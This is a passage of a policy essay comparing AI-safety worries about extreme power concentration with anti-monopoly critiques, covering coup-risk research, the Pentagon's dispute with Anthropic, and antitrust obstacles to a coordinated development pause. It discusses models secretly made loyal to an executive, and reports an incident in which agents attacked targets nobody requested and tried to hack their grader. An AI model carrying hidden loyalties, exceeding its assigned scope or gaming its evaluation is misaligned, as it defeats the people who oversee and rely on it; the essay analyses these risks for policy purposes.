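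Hadshar's fictional scenario combines these routes, and the Open Markets Institute might have written parts of it. A president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The government's economic models, which run on that company's systems, predict collapse if the merger fails. Citizens ask their AI assistants, most of which come from the two merging companies, and get persuasive arguments for the merger. The president's proposal "dies quietly". Brennan and colleagues at AI Now argue that companies turn market control into political influence through money and government dependence. Hadshar's scenario adds a third method, in which the companies' AI systems advise both the government and the public.

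### How much the two ideas overlap

The coups report lists a shrinking number of AI developers among its risk factors. Davidson and colleagues call this "concentration between AI projects" and expect it to grow, partly because the cost of developing a frontier model was growing 2.5-fold each year. They use an argument familiar in antitrust economics, comparing frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry where high fixed costs and low costs for each additional sale favour a single supplier.

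The prediction that the field would narrow hasn't come true so far, judging by how many developers release frontier models and how soon open-weight models catch up. Davidson and colleagues had listed some reasons why the field might stay crowded, including that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling threefold each year. They thought the reasons to expect narrowing were stronger.

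They could still be right later, because a short lag would matter much more if progress accelerated. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, nine times the recent pace. A developer that started three months behind and kept working at the old speed would, after three months, be about 27 months of progress behind. Today's market shares are little help in predicting whether this will happen.

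Concentrated power in this sense is also a different concept from market power, and no forecast can settle that difference. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is much greater with a single leading developer but still serious with several. A head of state can misuse AI bought in a perfectly competitive market, and a chief executive can corrupt a model without any market power.

### Four test cases

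Suppose ten labs have equal shares of the market for frontier models, and one lab's models are secretly loyal to its chief executive. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, the bottom of the range that American agencies call moderately concentrated. Customers can switch easily, and an antitrust official would find no reason to act.

The coup risk depends on who uses the corrupted models. Competition reduces it. If there are ten capable labs, the other nine have the skill to inspect a suspicious model, and an army that buys equally from all ten has only a tenth of its systems at risk. But defence contractors are not really independent suppliers if they all use the same lab's AI to design their weapons. Davidson and colleagues think they might do this because that lab's AI was the best. Marciniak makes a similar point about rival AI models that all depend on one company's cloud.

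**A closely supervised monopoly.** If one company had the whole market, the index would be 10,000. The company could charge high prices and neglect its customers, and the anti-monopoly movement would want to break it up. But a coup might be harder than in the first case if the company's board and staff, outside auditors, and several parties in the legislature could all see how it used its models.

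Finding supervisors who can do the job is difficult. If the monopolist's AI is much better than anyone else's, outsiders may lack the tools to find a hidden loyalty in it, so the supervisors would need access to the monopolist's own models. The choice of supervisors also matters. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight can make it harder for a company to grab power but easier for government officials to do so. A monopoly that answers only to the president may be more dangerous than one that answers to nobody in government.

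**One merged national project.** Some Americans, including a congressional commission, have called for an AI equivalent of the Manhattan Project. Government ownership of the project would end private monopoly profits in frontier AI, which some critics of corporate power might welcome. Schneier and Nathan Sanders have proposed nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them.

Davidson and colleagues consider a single project close to the worst arrangement. No rival could check its models for secret loyalties, the army would depend on one supplier, and without competitors for customers, the project would have less reason to share its best models. In one of their scenarios, the project's director begins with a respectable motive, fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and makes all future models loyal to himself. The researchers accept that a single project could also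 reduce racing between labs and improve security against theft. If a government does create one, they want courts and legislators to oversee it and several organisations to sell access to its models.

A public option should reassure both groups because it adds an independent public laboratory alongside the private ones, whereas nationalising and combining every laboratory would leave only one developer.

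When anyone can freely download the best frontier model, its developer can't charge much for it or cut off a customer, and an executive can't keep its abilities from everyone else. Researchers can also examine the model directly, though finding a hidden loyalty may still require training data that the developer hasn't published. If they miss one, it could carry over into every product that businesses build on the model.

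Free models don't give people equal power, because running them takes chips that somebody has to pay for. If each copy needs one processor, a company with a million processors can run 10,000 times as many copies as a university department with a hundred. Hadshar expects the rich to benefit more from AI for this reason. The concentration of chips and data centres, where the anti-monopoly movement has its best evidence, therefore also matters a good deal to the safety argument.

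Releasing a model's weights also ends the developer's control over its use, because anyone with modest skill can retrain a downloaded copy to ignore its safety rules, and the developer can't recall it. Davidson and colleagues would decide how widely to share AI abilities based on their type. They want strategic and political skills to be widely available, because it is more dangerous for one campaign to have a superhuman AI strategist than for ten to have one each. They would give hacking skills first to people who protect important systems, and keep military research restricted and overseen by several branches of government. This scheme is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its weights contain both the harmless and the dangerous skills.

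A government could also download the model and use it without accepting any supplier's conditions. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over such conditions in 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. In March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days.

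Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that an "overly constrained" model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars.

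Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree, according to *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

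One of the main protections that Davidson and colleagues proposed was for AI companies to write limits into their government contracts. They reasoned that a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. The case tests that protection, although nothing in it suggests that Hegseth was planning to seize power. The reasoning was correct in a narrow sense, since Anthropic kept its terms, but the Pentagon made the refusal extremely expensive, and other suppliers will have noticed. Contract terms look like a weaker protection than they did in 2025, at least until a court or Congress limits this kind of punishment.

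The case also shows the limits of telling AI to obey the law, because the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses. Governments often have surveillance powers that they barely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them use those powers fully without breaking any law. A safety researcher could reasonably want a supplier to forbid this. A defender of the Pentagon could reasonably reply that elected officials should decide what the armed forces do, and that Congress can change the law if it dislikes the results.

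Corporate concentration explains little of this. Anthropic was the leading seller of model access to businesses, but it didn't have enough market power to make its largest potential customers accept its conditions. Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that even Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another developer. If there are ten suppliers, a government that wants unrestricted AI needs only one willing to sell it. A sole supplier could have held out longer, but then one chief executive would be deciding what the army may do. Competition limits suppliers' power over the government, but it does much less to protect citizens from the government. That protection requires legislation that binds every supplier and the Pentagon.

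### Remedies that serve both concerns

Safety researchers and anti-monopoly critics can agree most easily on transparency. Hadshar thinks that knowing who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, would help guard against both coups and slower routes to concentrated power. An antitrust agency could use some of the same records to see whether a cloud company was denying chips to its rivals. The agency would want to keep competing companies from seeing each other's details, which they might use to collude, while safety researchers would want to keep the most sensitive details from foreign governments and terrorists.

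Outside audits also appeal to both groups, but the auditors would look for different things. A search for secret loyalties needs the training data, the code and a record of who changed it. Besanson and Celani's test for unfair treatment of rivals needs little more than response times. A law that simply required "independent audits" could satisfy one group and be useless to the other.

Both also want strong models to be widely available, but they may disagree about timing. When Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners and organisations that maintain critical software, it created the kind of advantage that worries competition economists. Yet Davidson and colleagues recommend releasing powerful hacking skills to defenders first. They would probably object only if the restriction lasted too long or left outside auditors without access.

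More surprisingly, the coups report supports structural changes close to those the anti-monopoly movement proposes. It favours "vertical disintegration", in which separate companies adapt models and sell access to them, so that decisions are spread among more organisations. It also favours discouraging AI developers from designing their own chips, though this could weaken competition by leaving Nvidia with fewer rivals.

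### Remedies that pull apart

Breaking up AI labs would give more organisations access to frontier AI, but it would also give more chief executives a chance to corrupt a model. If each lab's model had a 1% chance of acquiring a secret loyalty, the chance of at least one corrupted model among ten independent labs would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Each corrupted model would matter less, because nine others could compete with it and help to expose it. Davidson and colleagues regard a single project as more dangerous, so they must think this benefit outweighs the higher chance of corruption. Researchers who worry most about labs neglecting safety as they race each other may conclude that a single project is safer.

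Anti-monopoly campaigners and safety researchers disagree more sharply about releasing model weights. Campaigners see a free copy of the best model as a way around the companies that control access. Safety researchers may agree about today's models but still fear the release of one that could help design a biological weapon, because nobody could undo the release. The two groups disagree less about models well behind the frontier, because people already know what those models can do and have had time to prepare for them.

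A further problem, Davidson and colleagues point out, is that antitrust cases often take years. The Justice Department's advertising case against Google took more than three and a half years to reach a remedy. If AI progress accelerated as much as Davidson thinks possible, the industry could be very different by the end of a case that long. Davidson and colleagues also note that American law doesn't forbid a monopoly gained without anticompetitive conduct. Merger review is better suited to the risk because it happens before companies combine, provided that officials can still get honest advice about the merger.

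### Cooperation and distrust

The clearest example of the two communities working together is California's 2025 law on catastrophic AI risks, which Economic Security Project's California arm co-sponsored with two AI safety groups. The safety groups got safety duties for developers, and Economic Security Project got a plan for public computing, without either having to adopt the other's theory. Both communities also opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws, but that doesn't prove they coordinated.

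Safety researchers and the anti-monopoly movement have less contact in research. The coups report thanks about forty people by name, among them AI safety researchers and political scientists who study coups. Barry Lynn and the three people who wrote AI Now's *Artificial Power* are not on the list, though it is incomplete because the report also thanks "many other reviewers". 80,000 Hours names six organisations that have worked on extreme power concentration or taken an interest in it, including Forethought, the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research. None of the six comes from the anti-monopoly movement. Hadshar credits governments, lawyers, academics and civil society with working against more moderate forms of concentration, but treats the extreme form as a separate and badly neglected subject on which only a few dozen people work.

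This research is also funded separately from anti-monopoly work. In September 2025, the only public grant programme that Hadshar knew of for AI-enabled power concentration was worth $4 million, less than the $6.4 million in documented grants to the main anti-monopoly groups and fellows since 2023. Davidson and Finnveden did most of their research for the coups report while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving.

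AI Now openly distrusts talk of superintelligence, which Brennan and colleagues regard as advertising for the AI companies. The coups report relies on forecasts of superintelligence, some of them from the heads of those companies. But the report is poor advertising for the companies, because it names the same executives among the people most likely to stage a coup.

Safety researchers differ from critics of corporate power in temperament. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid adversarial language and prefers "power concentration" to "power grabs", because it fears provoking a scramble for power or giving ambitious people ideas. It tells most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. AI Now wants unions and local groups to lead a mass campaign against a "tech oligarchy". Organisers who rely on public anger would find it hard to campaign with researchers who worry about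 alarming powerful people, even if both supported the same bill.

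## The dispute over letting AI companies agree to slow down

In 2026 safety researchers and anti-monopoly critics came into direct conflict. AI companies began to say they might develop their models more slowly if their competitors did the same, and asked the American government to protect them from antitrust liability for making such an agreement. Many safety researchers had wanted an agreement like this for years. Much of the anti-monopoly movement thought some of the world's most powerful companies were asking for permission to collude.

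### Why two labs may hurry when both would rather wait

A made-up example shows why safety researchers want labs to coordinate. Labs A and B each have a new model nearly ready, and each can release it now or test it for another three months. The market is worth $20 billion in profit. The labs split it equally if they release at the same time, but a lab that releases first gets $15 billion and leaves the other $5 billion. Each hurried release adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident, which would cost both labs $15 billion in lawsuits and lost business. Their expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

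| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 12 |
| **A hurries** | A 12, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

If B waits, A earns $12 billion by hurrying and $10 billion by waiting. If B hurries, A earns $4 billion by hurrying and $2 billion by waiting. A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with $4 billion each, when they could have had $10 billion each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait won't solve it unless each lab can check on the other, because a lab that breaks its promise earns an extra $2 billion.

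Real labs have behaved much as the example predicts. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking every lab to pause its training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed the letter but no lab paused. A lab that stopped alone would now fall behind quickly. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, by the end of a six-month pause, rivals' systems would handle tasks almost three times as long as they could at the start.

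Suppose instead that the new models are perfectly safe, but finishing one early costs a lab an extra $4 billion. Each lab earns $6 billion if both hurry and $10 billion if both wait, while a lab that hurries alone earns $11 billion and leaves the other $5 billion. The labs face the same dilemma and would like the same agreement, but now it would prevent only competition. Customers would wait longer for a better model so that the labs could save a combined $8 billion. A regulator who saw only the agreement would struggle to tell this case from the dangerous one, and would depend on the labs for much of the evidence.

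An agreement could also protect labs A and B from a newcomer. If lab C is three months behind and has to stop when they do, it stays three months behind. If C is free to continue, it can catch up, so A and B have a strong reason to ask the government to restrain it. Safety rules can have a similar effect. A compulsory audit costing $50 million would be a small expense for a lab that earns $10 billion, but it could bankrupt a start-up.

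Smaller companies have raised concerns of this kind. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies about a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy that the rulebook stayed private. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) quotes critics who think the safety campaign is designed to sideline American companies that favour open-source models. These complaints come from or on behalf of competitors, who have interests of their own, but safety rules can sideline competitors even when the people proposing them are sincere.

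### Why antitrust law is suspicious of a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes some agreements between competitors illegal per se, meaning regardless of their justification. These include agreements to restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A pause is, on its face, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court could well treat it as an output restriction and never consider whether the danger that prompted the pause was real.

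An agreement to pause might also fail under the rule of reason. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so a court applying the Act can't accept the argument that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. AI labs would be making much the same argument if they defended a pause by saying that competition makes them careless.

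Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI labs than with the engineers, because the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have bought nothing from the labs. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and that didn't persuade the Court. The labs would probably do better to argue that cooperation improves competition. For example, customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, and a common test would help them compare models. This argument is a good defence of joint testing, but it does little to justify an agreement to stop work.

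The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the problem has been dealt with. Felstead compares three versions:

- **Voluntary.** Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This is fairly safe legally because Section 1 requires an agreement, but it leaves the labs in the dilemma they started with.
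- **Through an auditor.** Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The labs could defend this more easily, although one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output.
- **By formal agreement.** The labs commit themselves to one another. This is the version most likely to hold and the one most likely to be illegal per se.

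Features such as verification and penalties for cheating make a pause credible, but they are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists. In the two-lab example, a promise works only if the labs can enforce it, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use the enforcement clause as evidence against them.

Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year because a pause delayed a better chatbot. Their losses would total $240 million, and the companies could owe $720 million in damages. State attorneys general can also sue, and a friendly federal administration can't stop them.

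Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this prospect may deter labs even from clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing information. There is little evidence that it has. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have done so for fear of regulators, but a wish to keep unreleased models secret from a competitor would explain it just as well. It is more plausible that labs would be deterred from agreeing to a pause, because any competent lawyer would advise caution.

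### From a conditional pause to a request for a waiver

Anthropic asked for government limits before it raised the idea of a joint pause. On 10 June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks including cyberattacks and loss of control. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

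The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, then published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The essay argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and said that Anthropic would expect to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said a pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop on the same terms, and someone to decide what would trigger and end it. In July more than 1,200 lab employees added a public statement of their own.

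On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

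Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that "pacing" didn't mean halting training. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful for making AI safer.

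The legal trouble was in the second step. Amodei called parts of it "legally challenging" and said they needed government support. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work needn't wait for one, according to the Associated Press report in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Altman meant sharing test results and Amodei meant agreeing on the pace of development, but the difference made it harder to argue that the industry urgently needed the waiver.

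### The attempt in Congress and the subscribers' lawsuit

Congress had taken up a much smaller antitrust exemption before Amodei's essay. In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill that would let AI labs share information about threats without antitrust liability, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the defence policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress passes that bill every year, so senators can use it to pass measures that might not pass alone.

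The politics had become much worse by the time Gold's report appeared on 17 September. Two days earlier, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had accused AI executives of using warnings of catastrophe to lock in a monopoly. If they were about to destroy the world, he said, "how about, don't." Another Republican, Josh Hawley, said he would never consent to exemptions that let three or four companies collude, according to a Politico item reposted by Mark (2026) in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*.

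Cruz's answer assumes that a lab can simply stop. But in the two-lab example, a lab that stops alone gives up most of the market and the other lab still hurries, so the danger falls by only half. Hawley opposed the exemption but still supported limits on AI. As an alternative, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

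On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Altman and Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, as Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* But praising a competitor's proposal is not the same as promising to follow it, so the plaintiffs need evidence that the companies made commitments to one another. They also have to show that subscribers lost something as a result. Amodei's statement that some coordination would need government support gives the defence a good argument that the companies had not yet agreed to it.

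The lawsuit supports part of Felstead's case. The companies were sued after merely discussing a slowdown in public, so a lawyer who warned them about the risk would have been right. The lawsuit doesn't show that the companies would lose, or that the fear of losing stops useful work. Eleven days later, several of the same companies made safety promises together at the White House.

President Trump and six AI companies signed that accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Commitments of this kind carry little antitrust risk because they don't limit what anyone may develop or sell, but for the same reason they do little to slow the race. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms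 as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The administration was much less open to an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company could sincerely want both if it expects regulation to take years and wants an agreement in the meantime. But Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because a company that got the exemption first would have less reason to keep asking for regulation.

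Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A moat is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors. The administration had said in March that concentration in AI wasn't a problem because at least five labs were competing hard. An agreement among those labs on how fast to move would remove the administration's main reason for leaving the market alone.

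Much of the argument was confused because people used "exemption" to mean different things. The Banks–Schiff bill concerned information about threats, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for talks, and Law360 describes a broad shield for a slowdown. A senator could sensibly support the first and reject the last. The defence bill was still expected to pass before the end of the year (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*), so supporters of a small exemption had at least one more opportunity.

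### The anti-monopoly reply

Of the funded groups, the Open Markets Institute, whose funders include an investor in Anthropic, rejected the request for an exemption most bluntly. Its October paper, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026), calls the request "a ruse". The paper objects to giving the companies immunity, but it accepts safety talks between them as a stopgap and sets out to show how to structure them "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

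Existing law allows some such talks. As long as labs don't discuss prices or release dates, they can exchange test methods and accident reports, which courts would normally judge under the rule of reason. That would cover most of the cooperation on Felstead's list, including joint attempts to find flaws in models and common technical standards. It wouldn't cover a binding agreement on speed, which is safety researchers' top priority but also the agreement Hanley and Rao are most opposed to companies negotiating among themselves.

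"Ruse" is a claim about motive, and the evidence on motive is mixed. Anthropic would gain from a freeze while it was ahead, and Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, points out that it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But it accepted outside evaluators without waiting for a waiver or for its competitors, which a company interested only in immunity wouldn't have needed to do. The stronger objection is that even a sincere executive negotiating with competitors can produce an agreement that suits them all at their customers' expense.

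Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he calls the present situation a recipe for the worst outcomes. But he doesn't want the AI industry to regulate itself. Critics of corporate power can therefore fully accept the two-lab example and still reject the exemption, because someone other than the labs could set the terms.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and prominent anti-monopoly writer, would rely on companies' legal liability. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that the threat of lawsuits already deters companies from making dangerous products, partly because investors won't fund a product likely to ruin its maker. She thinks companies can share safety information without colluding, and that by colluding they could form a cartel protected from this pressure. She also opposes a special regulator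 for AI, which she expects the companies to capture, and wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to enforce the law.

The two-lab example partly supports her argument. Hurrying wins a lab an extra $5 billion of the market whatever the other lab does, but it also adds 20% of the cost of an accident to the lab's expected losses. If an accident costs the lab $15 billion, the added expected loss is $3 billion, so the lab gains by hurrying. If courts made each lab pay $30 billion for an accident, the added expected loss would be $6 billion, and both labs would wait without communicating.

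Liability works less well for the disasters that worry safety researchers most. A company worth $500 billion can't pay for $5 trillion of damage, so beyond a certain size a worse accident costs it nothing more. After a catastrophe, there might be no functioning court to sue in. Teachout answers that investors look ahead and would withhold their money, but investors kept funding the labs in 2026 despite the executives' warnings. She also wants further safety laws, which would have to provide most of the protection against extreme risks.

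AI Now's position on the exemption is less clear. In its 2025 chapter *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, published before the dispute, AI Now complained that most efforts made in the name of AI safety were voluntary and led by industry, and that they strengthened the companies' ties with government. The same complaint would apply to an agreement negotiated by the labs and to the White House accord, but not to a law that imposed limits on the labs.

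Project Glasswing, the consortium through which Anthropic gave selected partners its Claude Mythos Preview model, shows that safety cooperation can favour some companies over others even without an exemption. Companies outside the consortium had weaker tools than competitors inside it. An antitrust agency would want to know how Anthropic chose its partners and when everyone else would get access, and so should safety researchers who favour giving defenders a head start.

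Researchers who worry about extreme concentrations of power value having several independent labs, partly because each can check the others' models for hidden loyalties. If the labs' executives met regularly to decide how fast AI should advance, that small group would hold a good deal of unchecked power, and the labs might become less willing to expose one another.

### Ways to permit or require a slowdown

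Felstead doesn't want labs to have general immunity either, and accepts that concentration in the AI industry is a legitimate antitrust concern. He looks for narrower tools. One model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Another is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. In the delayed-chatbot example, that would reduce damages from $720 million to $240 million.

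The research law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't help with a pause. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, through a process that is public, limited in time and open to review. This is the most careful exemption proposed, but someone still has to decide whether the danger is real. The safeguard is weak if the labs decide, and a public body with the power to decide might as well order the pause itself.

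| Option | What it would allow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for sharing information | Exchanging threats, incidents and test results | Doesn't permit a slowdown |
| Exemption for agreed pauses | Stopping work after a failed safety test | Could shelter a cartel |
| Agency guidance | Cooperation of the kinds it describes | Doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs |
| Business review letter | One arrangement submitted in advance | Covers only that arrangement and doesn't bind private plaintiffs |
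| Limits set by law | Nothing by agreement; every covered lab must comply | Congress has to pass it |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that the major developers had already proved their incentives were wrong. The group isn't a representative sample of the profession, but a business lobby is unlikely to exaggerate opposition to cooperation between businesses.

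The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidance on cooperation between competitors fairly soon. They withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and had opened a public inquiry into the subject by June 2026. Ferguson, the FTC chair who doubts the companies' sincerity, voted against the withdrawal, so he could support new guidelines without changing his mind about an exemption. The agencies could state, for instance, that joint testing is normally lawful and that an agreement on release dates normally isn't.

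A business review letter is more specific. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which replies with its view of the plan under antitrust law. Several of the Chamber's experts liked this idea, and one asked for "prompt" replies. A letter would suit the version of a pause that runs through an auditor, because the department could check whether the contracts gave the labs any commercial information about one another.

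Neither guidance nor a letter would have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because both only give federal agencies' views and the plaintiffs were private citizens. A court might give those views some weight, but it would still have to follow the Professional Engineers decision. One of the Chamber's experts thought that decision arguably prevents agencies and courts from balancing lost competition against safety at all. Guidance therefore works well for sharing information but poorly for a joint slowdown.

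A legal limit avoids the problem. As Felstead points out, developers required by statute to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold would be obeying the law, not conspiring. He calls this the cleanest solution, though in June he thought it the least likely in the near term. It also deals with the two-lab race better than an agreement, because a lab that preferred to hurry couldn't refuse to join. The threshold would be hard to define, and large companies would lobby over it, but they would have to do so in a legislature where their competitors and critics could also be heard.

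By November Amodei had moved in this direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and govern the pace of frontier development. The second step of his plan, which in September had been for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law required it, was now for "democratic governments and industry" to govern the pace together. He still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

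The change narrowed his disagreement with Hanley and Rao, who also want Washington to take the lead, and with Hawley, who wanted Congress to act and opposed an exemption for the companies. It didn't resolve Teachout's objection to special rules for AI, and it left open how much say "industry" should have. An American law also can't restrain a lab in China. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Antitrust law has little bearing on an agreement between governments.

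## Whether the donors' own interests compromise the work

The Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation all backed the Anti-Monopoly Fund when it opened in 2019. In 2024 all three bought shares in Anthropic. A critic could accuse such donors of profiting from the advocacy they fund, of steering their grantees' findings, or of using private wealth to shape public policy. Any one of these accusations could be true of a donor without the others being true.

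### The Anthropic shares

Late in 2023 Mike Kubzansky, then head of Omidyar Network, heard that Anthropic was raising money. He called a contact there and offered an investor who would be "there for the returns, but also for the impact considerations", according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. He was too late for that round, but Anthropic soon told him about another chance to invest. The bankruptcy administrators of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in 2022, were selling its large stake in Anthropic to repay customers.

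Kubzansky called Ford's president, Darren Walker, and the heads of nearly a dozen other foundations. Some couldn't get approval before the auction deadline. A couple of others pulled out because they doubted that such a well-funded company needed their money. In March 2024 Ford committed $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and Nathan Cummings $1 million. Their $7.5 million was 0.85% of the $884 million sale, in which an Abu Dhabi investment company spent $500 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The money went to FTX's estate, so the purchase didn't pay for any of Anthropic's work on safety.

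The foundations hoped for influence instead. Kubzansky mainly asked that workers have a say when their employers bring in AI. Roy Swan, who runs Ford's mission investments, said investors like Ford offered an "objective viewpoint", and the president of Nathan Cummings called the purchase a chance to learn. Omidyar Network (2024) praised Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, for shielding the board from investors. In the same statement, it hoped that investors like itself would help protect the company's mission. It's hard to see how a small shareholder could do much to protect the mission if the trust limits shareholders' influence over the board.

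Published accounts of the size of the stake differ. Omidyar Network's statement mentions "just under 50,000 shares", in a sentence that could refer to all three buyers, while ImpactAlpha reports just under 250,000 for the three together. The smaller number is almost certainly Omidyar Network's own holding, because FTX sold 29.5 million shares for $884 million, or about $30 each, and at that price $1.5 million bought about 50,000 shares and $7.5 million bought about 250,000.

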